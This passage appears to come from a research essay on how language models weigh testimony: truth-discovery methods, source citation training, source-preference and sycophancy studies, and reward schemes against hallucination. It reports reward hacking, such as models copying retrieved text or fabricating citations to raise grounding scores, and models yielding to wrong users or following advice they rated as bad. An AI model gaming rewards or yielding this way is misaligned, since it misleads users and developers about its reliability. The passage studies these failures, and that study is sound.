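The method rates sites by their answers and answers by the sites that give them. Despite the apparent circularity, this can work without a site already known to be reliable, because independent sites have little reason to agree on a particular wrong year. But the sites must be right fairly often and make their mistakes independently, and a strict reductionist would want evidence of this that doesn't come from the sites themselves.

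If the mistakes aren't independent, the method can be badly wrong. Suppose site A is right about all four battles, but one person runs B and C and posts the same wrong years on both. After one round, the calculation rates B and C at 0.97 and A at 0.02. Further rounds push these ratings closer to 1 and 0. Sites that innocently copy from each other cause the same problem, and Dong and colleagues left the detection of copying to later work.

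A few independently established facts can correct this. If a developer establishes the true dates of the first two battles and fixes those answers in the calculation, A's record begins to affect the result. By the fifth round, A's dates for the other two battles also score higher than the alternatives. Someone who knew which facts the developer could check could still defeat the method by getting those right and lying about the rest.

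The method would also have worked poorly on bixonimania. In April 2024, the pages about the disease apparently all came from Osmanovic Thunström's team. Other medical sites didn't contradict them, since nobody there had heard of the disease, and the calculation doesn't count a site's failure to mention a claim as evidence against it.

### Teaching a model to name its source

A model trained mainly on good sources might still be unable to name them. In *Who Are All The Stochastic Parrots Imitating?*, Shaier, Hunter and von der Wense (2023) argue that models should have to cite sources, as students and journalists do, but only for objective claims that don't come from the user's own text. A model would need to cite a source when answering a question about penguins, but not when translating a sentence about them. They also warn that people tend to trust a claim more when it has a citation, and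 often don't check whether the citation supports it.

Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues (2024), in *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models*, tried to teach a model to cite its training documents from memory. They created 100,000 short documents about fictional people, with facts such as where they worked or studied. Each document had its own identifier, built from the first three letters of each surname in it, so a document about people named Brown, Goodwin, Austin and Johnston was labelled "bro-goo-aus-joh". They trained TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters, on all the documents. They then used half of the documents to teach the model to answer questions and give the right identifier, and tested it on the other half.

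The model's ability to cite its sources depended heavily on where the identifier appeared. When it appeared only once, at the beginning or end of a document, the model learned the facts but usually couldn't cite the document for them. Khalifa and colleagues suspect that the model had linked the identifier to the document as a whole instead of to each fact. When the identifier appeared after every sentence, the model answered 88.8% of the questions correctly and, for 47.3% of those, gave the right document as its first choice. It therefore got both the answer and the source right about 42% of the time. That is impressive with 100,000 documents to choose from, but more than half the citations for correct answers were wrong.

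Repeating the identifiers increased the amount of training text by about 80% and made the model worse at predicting ordinary English. Another method put the identifier only once, at the end, and taught the model to recite the rest of the document before citing it. This also worked reasonably well and harmed the model's English less, but it made answers longer. Both methods required training on several versions of each document, with the sentences in different orders.

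The test was also easier than real citation in some ways. Each fact appeared in only one document, so it had only one right source. The researchers also prevented the model from producing identifiers that didn't exist. An ordinary chatbot has no such restriction and can invent a paper. The researchers suggest limiting the method to sources that developers consider reliable, such as Wikipedia, which would reduce the cost. But then the model couldn't name the source of a claim it had learned from a tabloid, and users would most want to know when a claim came from an unreliable source.

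### Tracing an answer from outside the model

A cited source can support an answer even if the model didn't learn the answer from it. Such a citation is enough for Shaier and colleagues, who want users to be able to check claims, but not for a developer who wants to find out why a model gives a false answer and remove the text responsible. Suppose Sally learned about broccoli from the *Enquirer* and later finds a *Times* article that confirms what she read. The article supports her belief well, but it doesn't explain how she came to have it.

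Influence functions look for the cause of a model's output by estimating how much it would change if a particular training document had counted for slightly more or less. Roger Grosse and colleagues scaled the method up to large language models in 2023 and found that in larger models, the most influential documents tended to resemble the output more in their ideas and less in their wording. Feng's proof that two sources with the same value can't be told apart doesn't rule this method out, because influence functions also use the model's weights. However, they give only estimates and require a lot of computation. For a fact like the capital of Australia, thousands of pages probably each contributed a little, so there may be no single source.

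Searching the training text for the words of the answer is much simpler. OLMoTrace, which the Allen Institute for AI released in 2025, finds passages in the training data of the institute's own models that match their answers word for word. If one of those models repeated a sentence about bixonimania from a preprint, the tool could find the preprint. But a match shows only that the words were in the training data, not that the model learned the claim there, and the tool would miss a source that the model had paraphrased.

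Both methods require access to the training text, and influence functions also require the weights. The institute publishes the text and weights for its models, but most companies don't publish their training data, so an outsider usually can't trace a claim that a commercial chatbot makes from memory.

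## How well models judge sources they can see

When a chatbot answers from a web search, the page is in its input, usually with its address, so nobody has to trace the claim through its training data. But the model also has to judge whether the page is any good. In April 2024, Copilot probably had a page about bixonimania in its input, and it still described the disease as real.

People face the same task whenever someone tells them something. In *Epistemic vigilance*, Sperber, Clément and colleagues (2010) argue that humans have mental mechanisms for epistemic vigilance, the capacity to assess both the source of a message and its content. People need these mechanisms because they depend on what others say and can be misled by mistakes and lies. Someone buying a used car, for example, can consider whether the seller knows about cars and would gain from hiding a fault, and can also check the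 seller's claims by looking under the bonnet. Vigilance isn't distrust, since a vigilant buyer will believe a seller whose claims pass these checks. Sperber and colleagues think honesty is a bigger problem than competence, because a speaker's interests rarely match the hearer's exactly.

Michaelian, who found that monitoring speakers works no better than blind trust, also questioned this account. Sperber (2013) replied in *Speakers are honest because hearers are vigilant* that speakers are honest largely because hearers are on their guard. If he is right, counting only the lies that hearers catch understates how much vigilance helps, because it leaves out the lies that vigilance deters. A chatbot that believes anything may also give people who publish web pages less reason to be honest.

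### Which sources models favour

Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, tested how 13 open-weight models, which anyone can download, choose between sources that disagree. They created 7,440 conflicts about fictional people, places and products, so the models couldn't have learned the answers in training. In each conflict, two tables described the same thing but differed in one detail, such as a person's nationality, and the model had to pick one answer. Each table came from an invented government office, newspaper, private individual or social media user.

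A model may lean towards an answer for reasons that have nothing to do with its source. Schuster and colleagues therefore asked each question without sources as well, and measured the change:

preference = P(answer A, with sources) − P(answer A, without sources)

Suppose a model gives "Canadian" a probability of 55% when neither table has a source. If this rises to 70% when the "Canadian" table is attributed to a government office and the "Danish" table to a social media user, the model's preference for the government office is 15 percentage points. The researchers also presented the tables in both orders, because models often favour an answer based on its position.

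All 13 models favoured a table with a source over one marked "No source available". Their combined ranking put government first, newspapers second, and private individuals and social media users last. Eleven models ranked both kinds of institution above both kinds of individual. The models also favoured newspapers with larger circulations and users with more followers, while a person's age, gender or academic title made little difference.

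These preferences can't show whether the models judge sources well, because neither table was true. Without sources, the models had no basis for choosing. Yet when Schuster and colleagues added the option "Can't be answered", seven of the 13 models gave it an average probability below 3% in these cases. The most cautious model, Qwen2.5-32B, gave it 59%. Naming the sources made little difference to how often most models abstained.

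### Saying it twice

Repetition reversed the ranking. When two social media users gave one answer in separate, identical tables and a government office gave another, every model favoured the social media users. The repeated table shifted preferences by an average of 34 points. The models might have been responding sensibly to a second source, so Schuster and colleagues tried two variations. When they named both users above a single table, the average shift was only 6 points, and the models went back to favouring the government. When they showed the same user's table twice, the shift was 30 points.

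The models responded mostly to the number of copies and much less to the number of witnesses, which is close to the opposite of what the evidence supports. Telling them to assess credibility and disregard "simple repetition" helped, but usually not enough to restore the original ranking.

Schuster and colleagues then trained one small model, Gemma-3-4B, to ignore repetition. They froze the original model and fine-tuned a copy on pairs of prompts that were identical except that one repeated a table. The training pushed the copy's answer to the prompt with the repetition towards the original's answer to the prompt without it. A smaller penalty applied when the copy's answers to ordinary prompts moved away from the original's.

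They combined this training with an instruction to consider credibility. When a government table conflicted with one that had no source, the effect of repetition fell by 79%, from 45.9 points to 9.6. The model kept about 73% of its original preference for the government table. The training had used only newspapers and private individuals as sources, so the improvement carried over to new kinds of source.

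That is a good result for one small model. The training taught it to discount copies but couldn't teach it to count independent sources, because no example contained two different sources that agreed. Schuster and colleagues also point out that a developer could have deleted the duplicate tables in their test instead. Deleting duplicates is much harder on the web, where copies often differ in wording.

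### When the only source is a bad one

*The SMeL Test* (Ahdritz and Kleiman, 2025) tested models on sources that no careful reader would rely on. GPT-4o wrote documents about invented government agencies, crimes and natural disasters. Some imitated Encyclopaedia Britannica, Wikipedia or the *New York Times*. Others imitated Reddit, 4chan, fan fiction or rambling conspiracy theories with no named author. Models received these documents, labelled with their sources and mixed with irrelevant web pages, and were told to discard less trustworthy sources.

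The test has three tasks:

- **Ignoring a dubious source.** Only an untrustworthy document answers the question, so the model should say "I don't know".
- **Resolving a contradiction.** A good document and a bad one give different figures, and the model should give the good document's figure.
- **Filtering a summary.** The model summarises a subject using a good document and a bad one, and should leave out the fact that appears only in the bad one.

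Ahdritz and Kleiman call every failure a hallucination, a competing definition that depends on the claim's source rather than its truth. The table gives the failure rates when the bad document was a conspiracy theory and any good document imitated the *New York Times*.

| Model | Ignoring a dubious source | Resolving a contradiction | Filtering a summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 100.0% | 41.7% | 72.2% |
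| Gemma 3 27B | 100.0% | 28.8% | 64.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 96.2% | 41.0% | 47.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.2% | 43.0% | 52.8% |
| GPT-4o | 99.3% | 16.8% | 33.3% |
| Claude 3.7 | 83.2% | 14.7% | 37.1% |
| o3-mini | 99.7% | 7.3% | 26.7% |
| o4-mini | 99.7% | 5.7% | 31.3% |
| o3 | 100.0% | 4.7% | 42.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 46.7% | 6.7% | 6.7% |

The last four models, which write out their reasoning before they answer, were much better at resolving contradictions. But although o3 nearly always chose the newspaper's figure over the conspiracy theorist's, it repeated the conspiracy theorist's figure every time that figure was the only one available. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the only model that often declined to answer, and even it repeated figures from fan fiction 71% of the time.

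The prompt may explain some of these failures, because it allowed only a bare answer or "I don't know". A model couldn't say that a story on a fan fiction site gives the agency's budget as $9.5 billion. Of the two allowed responses, "I don't know" was still the right one. An anti-reductionist would agree, since default trust doesn't cover fiction, and 4chan's reputation is an undercutting defeater for anything posted there.

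When asked, the models could identify which sources were better. In one summary task, Gemini 2.5 Pro's reasoning described fan fiction as creative writing to be treated with caution, but its summary then mentioned a "Climate Resilience Grant Program" that appeared only in the story.

Companies have since replaced most of these models, but newer ones have a similar problem. In *Under the Influence*, Robinson, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2026) gave six models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Terra, advice from another model on tasks such as choosing the best online listing without falling for a scam. Bad advice lowered their success rate by an average of 41 percentage points. Yet when the researchers asked the models to rate the suggested actions from −1 to 1, they rated bad advice −0.47 on average and good advice 0.54. There were only 24 tasks, so the exact figures are uncertain, but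 the models' ratings were clearly better than their choices.

### Yielding less and judging better

Users are also sources, and a chatbot has to respond when one of them says its answer is wrong. It needs to accept corrections without letting users talk it out of right answers. Basta, Haghighi and colleagues (2026), in *Correction or Manipulation?*, tested seven models on questions that each model had answered the same way several times. A simulated user pushed for a wrong answer if the model's was right, and for the right answer if the model's was wrong. The simulated users made the same kinds of appeal in both cases and never gave an argument.

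The researchers recorded *H*, the share of conversations in which the model gave in to a user who was right, and *F*, the share in which it gave in to a user who was wrong. They then used signal detection theory, a standard way to analyse yes-or-no decisions under uncertainty, to calculate two quantities:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

The function *z* converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 80% becomes 0.84 and 20% becomes −0.84. A higher *d′* means the model is better at telling which users it should yield to. A higher *c* means it is more reluctant to yield to anyone.

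Suppose a model gives in to 80% of users who are right and 50% of users who are wrong, and a new instruction lowers those figures to 50% and 20%. *d′* stays at 0.84, so the model is no better at telling which users are right. Only *c* has changed, from −0.42 to 0.42, because the model now rejects more good corrections along with the bad ones. Its developer could still truthfully announce that the model abandons far fewer right answers.

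GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6 Luna Pro did best by a wide margin. When users pushed for an answer, their *d′* was between 1.5 and 1.8, and they gave in to wrong users in at most 25% of conversations. DeepSeek-V3.2 and the three Ministral models had a *d′* below 0.9. Llama 3.3 70B gave in to nearly everyone, so its *d′* means little.

Some of the users cited a textbook without saying what was in it, and the model couldn't open the book to check. The table compares how often models gave in to these users and to users who disagreed without citing a source, some of whom mentioned their occupation.

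| Model | Wrong user disagrees | Wrong user cites a book | Right user disagrees | Right user cites a book |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna Pro | 2.8% | 14.0% | 39.5% | 69.7% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 4.0% | 14.0% | 46.0% | 66.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 55.3% | 97.3% | 79.1% | 92.7% |
| Ministral 3 14B | 52.7% | 78.0% | 83.0% | 86.4% |
| Ministral 3 8B | 55.5% | 80.7% | 83.9% | 90.5% |
| Ministral 3 3B | 74.0% | 74.0% | 89.6% | 85.9% |
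| Llama 3.3 70B | 98.8% | 96.0% | 99.1% | 98.0% |

Citations made five of the models, including both GPT-6 models, more likely to yield to the user, and made DeepSeek and the three Ministral models worse at telling right users from wrong ones. The wrong users cited invented textbooks and the right users cited real ones, so a model that could recognise an invented title had an extra clue, but no model clearly did better when users gave citations.

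More forceful wording made little difference, but repetition changed answers here too. GPT-6 Luna gave up 25% of its right answers when a user just kept repeating "No, the answer is" followed by a wrong answer.

A model could get a good *d′* score without judging the user at all, by giving in whenever it was unsure. Its right and wrong answers are to different questions, and the questions it gets wrong are probably harder, so it would give in more often when it was wrong. Basta and colleagues reduced this problem by using only questions that the model answered consistently, but they couldn't remove it.

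They also told three of the models to change an answer only if an argument or fact held up when checked, and to treat insistence or claimed expertise only as a reason to check again. When users claimed expertise, this instruction reduced how often GPT-6 Luna gave in to wrong users from 6.7% to 0.7%, but it also reduced how often the model gave in to right users from 60.8% to 31.9%, and *d′* hardly changed. If every conversation ended in either the model's original answer or the user's, the instruction would leave GPT-6 Luna with more right answers only when fewer than about 17% of objections were correct. The instruction barely affected Ministral 3 3B. It improved Llama's *d′*, though partly because Llama had been giving in to almost everyone.

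The instruction had little chance to help, because no user offered an argument or a fact. People who know the right answer can often explain it, so a model that asks for reasons might do much better with such users.

Robinson and colleagues' remedy for bad advice raised success rates by 36 points when the advice was bad, but it also lowered them by 17 when the advice was good. In their system, the model evaluates the suggested action without seeing the adviser's wording, and separately decides what it would do alone. The system also keeps an estimate of the adviser's usefulness, which starts at 0.5 and changes with each evaluation. If the adviser and the model disagree, the system follows the adviser only if this estimate is higher than the model's expected success rate on its own. Good advice with the average rating of 0.54 raises the estimate only to about 0.57, so the system would ignore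 it if the model's expected success rate were 70%.

### What developers tell their models

Developers' published rules cover whose instructions a model should follow more than whose facts it should believe. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which Anthropic uses in training, describes how the company wants its models to behave. It tells Claude to treat instructions in documents, search results and tool outputs as information, not as orders. If a user shares an email that says "forward this to everyone", Claude should take that into account but do what the user wants. The constitution also asks Claude to trust an information channel only as far as its security warrants, and to treat other AI agents with good faith while staying on guard. This comes closest to Goldberg and Henderson's version of anti-reductionism, in which a hearer trusts by default but watches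 for trouble.

OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes a "Chain of Command" for deciding which instructions apply when those from OpenAI, developers and users conflict. The commentary *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, about the February 2025 version, adds that models ignore untrusted data by default. Web pages and uploaded files normally count as untrusted. A model can still use the information in them, but commands they contain have no authority unless someone higher in the chain grants it. In form, this resembles the reductionist demand for positive reasons.

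The resemblance is limited because permission to give instructions is different from credibility. The bixonimania preprints contained no instructions, so a model could follow both companies' rules about instructions perfectly and still repeat that the disease affects one person in 90,000.

### Default trust or positive reasons

Default trust with alertness requires a hearer to notice signs of trouble and then withhold belief. The models often noticed the signs but didn't withhold belief. They rated bad advice as harmful but followed it, or identified a page as fan fiction but used its facts. A rule of trusting by default lets models like these believe a source without the safeguard that is supposed to accompany that trust.

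For pages from the open web, the evidence supports requiring a positive reason before a model states a claim as fact. Fricker's weaker requirement is the more sensible version because it lets a hearer use background knowledge that came from other people. The requirement will make a model withhold some true claims, but this does less harm with a web page than with a user's correction, because the model can report what the page says without endorsing it, or look for a better source. Models should still trust users' statements about their own lives by default, and Basta and colleagues' instruction made an exception for them.

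An anti-reductionist can reply that the problem is the models' lack of alertness to warning signs, not default trust. The GPT-6 models were fairly good at telling right users from wrong ones without being told to demand reasons, and telling GPT-6 Luna to demand them made it reject many good corrections. If future models reliably act on the warning signs they detect, default trust could work well and lead them to reject fewer true reports. The case for requiring positive reasons therefore depends on how models behave now.

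The models in Schuster and colleagues' study favoured government offices over social media users, but that doesn't show they had positive reasons to trust a source. A person has a reason to trust a civil registry about a date of birth, because registries record births, but much less reason to trust it about eye diseases. Fricker asks whether a speaker is competent on the matter at hand, which can't be determined from a ranking by type. The models generally ranked newspapers above individuals, but Schuster and colleagues mention a 1951 study in which Americans found the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer more credible on atomic submarines than the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*.

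A model can also use a ranking to tell which of two sources is better, but not whether either is good enough. That may be why o3 could choose the newspaper over the conspiracy theorist but couldn't reject the conspiracy theorist when that was the only source. And if repeating a table can reverse the ranking, the source's reliability has little effect on the answer.

Finally, a source's label is easy to fake. *From Evidence to Belief* (Kim, Kim and Thorne, 2025) found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o stated higher confidence when evidence came from a reputable source than from an anonymous post, though their accuracy didn't always improve. A model that ranked sources only by type would have favoured Osmanovic Thunström's preprints over an anonymous blog because they named a university, even though the university was fictional. To have a reason to trust the preprints, the model would have needed evidence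 that the university was real and that its researchers were usually right about eyes.

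## How to score and reward claims that rest on someone's word

A model is unlikely to learn to check whether a university exists unless checking raises its score in training. Under the usual marking, a wrong answer scores no lower than "I don't know", so a model that finds no good evidence does best by guessing.

### Why models guess

Kalai and colleagues explain guessing separately for the two stages of training. For pretraining, they compare producing true statements with recognising them. Half the statements in their recognition test are valid ones from the training distribution, and half are errors picked at random. Any language model can take this test. A statement counts as "valid" if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. If |V| is the number of valid statements, then

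error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V|/|E| − δ

So a model that can't distinguish valid statements from errors will also produce errors. To see where the 2 comes from, suppose the model gives some error a probability above 1/|E|, so it is wrongly classified as valid. That error makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test, so the model produces it more than twice as often as it appears there. The model can also fail the test by giving a valid statement too little probability. If δ and |V|/|E| are small, nearly all the missing probability goes to errors.

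The last term, δ, is the difference between the total probability the model gives to statements above the threshold and their total probability in the training distribution. Pretraining tends to keep δ small, because otherwise the model could predict text better just by scaling those probabilities up or down.

A question about a birthday that isn't in the training data has 364 wrong answers and two valid ones, the right date and "I don't know". If the model misclassifies 30% of the test and δ is zero, at least 59% of its answers will be wrong.

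Kalai and colleagues call a small δ a form of calibration, but this kind of calibration concerns how a model spreads probability over texts, not whether its stated confidence is right. The theorem doesn't imply that hallucination is inevitable. A program could answer what it can from a database and a calculator, say "I don't know" to everything else, and never make an error. It would have a large δ, and post-training can produce models like that.

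An earlier result by Kalai and Vempala, in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, concerns arbitrary facts, which a model can't work out from other facts. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. This is because birthdays that appear once indicate how many others never appear at all, not because the model forgets whatever it reads once. Similarly, if a fifth of the butterflies in a collector's net belong to species caught only once, about a fifth of future catches will probably be new species. The 2025 version of the theorem allows for prompts and for "I don't know", and subtracts correction terms. With 100 million training examples and δ at zero, these terms total about two percentage points.

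Made-up references need another explanation, because people usually mention a publication more than once. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the *Nature* version of the theory, suggest that a neural network is a worse way to store titles than a database.

All these proofs assume that every training text is true, which sets aside the main problem with testimony. Kalai and colleagues list "garbage in, garbage out" as a further cause of errors but don't treat it formally. In their theory, one report of a birthday is enough to settle it, so a model goes wrong only when it lacks a report or has learned it badly. Copying can also make the theory's estimate misleading. If people copied the bixonimania claim onto many pages, it would no longer count as a fact seen once, but it would still be false.

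Post-training could remove many errors, but developers judge their models partly by benchmark scores. Kalai and colleagues looked at ten popular benchmarks and found that nine marked answers only as right or wrong, so a model could earn points by guessing but not by saying "I don't know." Ranking models by accuracy can therefore favor one that makes more errors. In their example from SimpleQA, OpenAI's o4-mini ranked higher with 24% of its answers right and 75% wrong, while the newer GPT-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong and declined to answer the rest.

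### The price of a wrong answer

An examiner can discourage guessing by taking off marks for wrong answers. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0 and a wrong answer costs *L* points. If the model has a probability *q* of being right, its expected score for answering is

q − L × (1 − q)

This is above zero only if q > L / (1 + L). To make answering worthwhile only above a confidence of *t*, the examiner sets t = L / (1 + L), which rearranges to

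L = t / (1 − t)

For t = 0.75, the penalty for a wrong answer is 0.75 / 0.25 = 3. (The 2025 preprint misprints it as 2.) A model that is 80% sure has an expected score of 0.8 − 3 × 0.2 = 0.2, so it should answer. At 70%, the expected score is 0.7 − 3 × 0.3 = −0.2, so it should abstain.

Exams such as the American SAT used to penalize wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues propose adding such penalties to mainstream benchmarks and stating them in the question, so that a model can guess when there is no penalty and hold back when there is one. They tried this on SimpleQA with four leading models from late 2025. Under a penalty of 1, GPT-5 averaged 0.05 points when its instructions didn't mention the penalty and 0.18 when they did. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below the zero they would have got by never answering, even though their instructions stated the penalty.

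The marking also determines which improvements look worthwhile. The researchers had each model answer twice and abstain if the answers disagreed. When the instructions didn't mention the marking, this method lowered Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 0.71 to 0.61 but raised its score under a penalty of 1 from 0.43 to 0.52.

### Calibrated overall, but not by source

If a model's stated confidence were well calibrated, the source of its claims might seem unimportant. People use rain forecasts to decide whether to carry an umbrella without knowing any meteorology. Calibration also removes most of the objection to guessing. Kalai and colleagues give the example "I'm 1/365 certain that Kalai's birthday is March 7th", which is an odd remark but wouldn't mislead anyone.

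However, a model can be calibrated overall and still treat good and bad sources alike. Suppose half of its claims come from sources that are right 95% of the time and half from sources that are right 65% of the time. If it states 80% confidence in all of them, it is calibrated, because 80% of them are true. At t = 0.75 it answers every question, since 80% is above the threshold. It averages 0.95 − 3 × 0.05 = 0.80 points on claims from the better sources and 0.65 − 3 × 0.35 = −0.40 on claims from the weaker ones. Its overall average is 0.20, but it would be 0.40 if the model abstained on the weaker half.

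The loss depends on the threshold:

| Threshold | Penalty | States 80% for everything | States 95% or 65%, by source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 0.75 | 3 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| 0.90 | 9 | 0.00 | 0.25 |

At a threshold of 0.50, both models answer everything, so the source makes no difference. At 0.90, the model that assigns 80% confidence to every claim makes the opposite mistake and withholds claims that are 95% reliable.

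A model is calibrated by source if its confidence is right for each source separately. For every source *s* and every stated confidence *c*,

P(claim is true | confidence is c, source is s) = c

This adapts multicalibration, a stricter standard that requires a predictor to be calibrated within every group, even if the groups overlap. *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models* (2026) applies it to groups such as medical questions. The error for a group is the average squared gap between stated confidence and the share of claims that are true. In the example above, the gap is 0.15 for both kinds of source, so each has an error of 0.0225, while the error over all claims is zero.

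Warrant is useful here largely because it helps indicate which claims are likely to be true. If a model's confidence already reflected all the information it had about a claim, considering the source again would gain it no points. But developers measure calibration on past questions, and in April 2024 no past question involved Izgubljenovic. When a hoax comes to light, a model can lower its confidence in the claims that rest on the hoaxer only if it has stored which claims those are, as well as its confidence in each.

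Calibration by source is also hard to measure. If a website is right on 13 of 20 checked claims, its true reliability could plausibly be 80%. Developers may therefore have to group sources by type, which hides differences between subjects. For claims a model makes from memory, they often can't identify the source.

### Five marks for the same answer

Suppose that in May 2024 a user asks how common bixonimania is, and the model finds only a preprint's abstract. The table shows how different schemes might score three answers. The penalty for a false claim is 3, and the grader puts the preprint's reliability at 10%.

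| Answer | Truth only | No contradiction found | Supporting source | Support × reliability | Attribution as its own claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "It affects one person in 90,000." | −3 | 1 | 1 | 0.1 | −3 |
| "A preprint gives a figure of one in 90,000." | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 1 |
| "I don't know." | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Under "truth only", the answer that names the preprint gets 0 because it doesn't commit the model to a figure. This scheme gives the best results here, but the grader must already know that the disease is fictional.

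### Rewarding truth

Several recent training methods use an answer key as their only standard. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives 1 point for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer, which sets the confidence threshold for answering at 0.5. It uses GRPO, a common training method that samples several answers to each question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If wrong answers and abstentions both score −1, training on a group that contains only those two does not favor abstaining.

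The TruthRL paper tested Llama 3.1 8B with retrieved documents on four sets of questions. With right-or-wrong rewards, the model averaged 52.2% right and 47.7% wrong. With TruthRL, it averaged 44.4% right and 18.8% wrong. That is a large improvement for users who dislike errors, but if a right answer earned 1 point and a wrong answer lost 3, the model would still average −0.12, below the 0 it would score by never answering.

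Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, have the model state a confidence *c* along with its answer. Their method, RLCR, uses the reward

R = correct − (c − correct)²

where "correct" is 1 or 0. The squared part is the Brier score, a standard measure of forecasts. If an answer has a probability *p* of being right, the best confidence to state is *p*, and the expected reward is then p − p(1 − p) = p². This rises with *p*, so the model should also choose the answer most likely to be right. Not every measure of forecasts has this property. With a logarithmic penalty in place of the squared one, an honest 50% answer would expect about −0.19, while an absurd answer with 0% confidence would score 0.

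In one experiment, researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model on questions that require combining two paragraphs, and removed one or both paragraphs from two-thirds of the examples. The average gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy was 0.03, compared with 0.37 after ordinary right-or-wrong training, while accuracy was about the same (62.1% compared with 63.0%). On six other datasets, the gap was 0.21, compared with 0.46 after ordinary training. The experiment tested whether the model can detect missing evidence, but not whether it can detect false evidence.

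RLCR gives a model some reason to consider sources, even though its formula has no term for them. In the example with 95% and 65% sources, stating 80% confidence for every claim gives an average squared error of 0.16, while stating the right figure for each source gives 0.1375. The model can get this small gain only if it can tell the sources apart.

Another aim is a model that follows whatever confidence threshold the user sets. An earlier attempt failed, and He, He and colleagues (2026) found out why in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*. GRPO usually divides each score's distance from the group average by the spread of the scores. If six of eight sampled answers are wrong and two abstain, each abstention then gets 1.73 and each wrong answer gets −0.58, whether the penalty for a wrong answer is 1 or 9. Training therefore doesn't teach the model to respond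 to the size of the penalty. He and colleagues removed the division. They also shrank the rewards at high thresholds as training went on, because the largest penalties otherwise made training unstable.

When the threshold rose from 0.1 to 0.9, their 4-billion-parameter model went from abstaining on about 19% of questions to 49%, and the accuracy of its answers rose from 68% to 81%. The results were much worse for obscure facts, which a model can know only from testimony. On SimpleQA Verified, their 30-billion-parameter model averaged −0.132 points across thresholds, which was better than the score of about −0.31 for both RLCR and ordinary training, but worse than the zero it would have scored by never answering.

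Two other papers vary the penalty. *CalibraRL* (2026) penalizes confident errors more heavily and adjusts the reward for abstaining according to how often the model's other attempts at the same question were right. *I-CALM* (2026) leaves the model unchanged and states the payoffs in the prompt.

All these methods give a true claim the same reward whether it comes from a fan site or a birth register. This is close to the reliabilist view that a speaker has to be right often enough but doesn't have to show why. A model can game such a reward by learning the grader's mistakes where the answer key is wrong or, in long answers, by sticking to safe, trivial claims.

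### Accepting what nothing contradicts

Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, use what they call a binary retrieval-augmented reward, which doesn't require an answer key. For each training question, they collect up to ten web pages, and another model compares the whole answer with the most relevant passages. The answer earns 1 if that model finds no contradiction and 0 if it finds any.

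Chen and colleagues' method comes closest to Presumptive Right, the anti-reductionist principle that a report is acceptable unless there is a defeater. The method accepts the model's claims by default and takes defeaters from web pages. Chen and colleagues assume that these pages are reliable, so a false page can also defeat a true answer.

Training with the binary reward cut Qwen3-8B's share of wrong answers on short questions from 60.6% to 27.6%, and the model kept its accuracy when asked to make its best guess. In long answers, the rate of false claims fell by 39%. The binary reward lowered the model's score on a test of general helpfulness by 1.4%, while a reward that gave partial credit for each supported claim lowered it by 22.8%.

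The obvious way to game this reward is to invent details that no page mentions. In May 2024, an answer that described the fake disease bixonimania as real would probably have earned full marks, because no medical site had yet denied that it existed. "I don't know" also earns full marks every time, so a model can never score higher by answering. A separate penalty for drifting too far from the original model keeps the trained model from abstaining on everything.

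### Requiring a source

A stricter grader requires support for every claim that needs it. *DR Tulu* (2025) trains a research assistant with a judge that gives each cited claim 1, 0.5 or 0, depending on how well the cited passages support it. An uncited claim gets 1 only if it doesn't need a citation. The model also earns points for the share of its citations that match documents it retrieved, which guards against invented references. *EvidenceRL* (2026) also rewards consistency with the supplied evidence claim by claim, and *SOAR* (2026) rewards a search agent for keeping to the source it declares.

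These rewards resemble reductionism in that they require a positive reason. But the reason is more testimony, and nobody checks whether it is reliable. The rewards fit the idea of passing the buck better, because a user who doubts a claim can go to its source.

Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *Copying Is Not Grounding*, showed that a model can easily game this kind of reward. They rewarded Qwen3.5-9B for the share of its sentences that the retrieved passages supported. Sentences it wrote itself lacked support 3.7 times as often as sentences it copied from the passages, so it learned to copy. The share of copied text rose from 38.8% to 72.8%, and the average answer shrank from 74 words to 14. The reward rose from 87.1 to 98.9, while the share of answers containing the expected facts fell from 45.5% to 27.6%. When the researchers penalised copying, the model declined to answer 64.5% of the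 questions.

Their remedy gives credit to a sentence only if the model wrote it, the passages support it and it adds something to the question. It also compares individual sentences instead of whole answers, so that a copied sentence can't benefit from good ones around it. Typically, across four models and five sets of questions, the share of the models' own sentences that the passages didn't support fell by 38%, and the number of supported ones rose by 46%. Pham and colleagues point out that a copied sentence "inherits its source's reliability", but so does a faithful paraphrase, so a model that summarised the bixonimania abstract in its own words would still get full credit.

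If a grader only counts citations, a model can score well with fabricated ones. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) tested pretrained models and their post-trained versions on 900 questions about law, science and medicine. Overall, post-training raised the rate of fabricated citations from 4.8% to 56.7%. Asking for citations increased fabrication in the post-trained versions but not in the three original pretrained models, a difference in effect of 47.8 percentage points. Naboulsi also trained a simple scorer on surface features of citations, without information about which ones existed. It scored the post-trained answers higher 86% of the time, mainly because they contained more citations. Naboulsi calls reward hacking possible but unproven, since the models may just have been following the instruction to cite. An experiment that changed the reward during training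 could settle the question.

### Weighting the source

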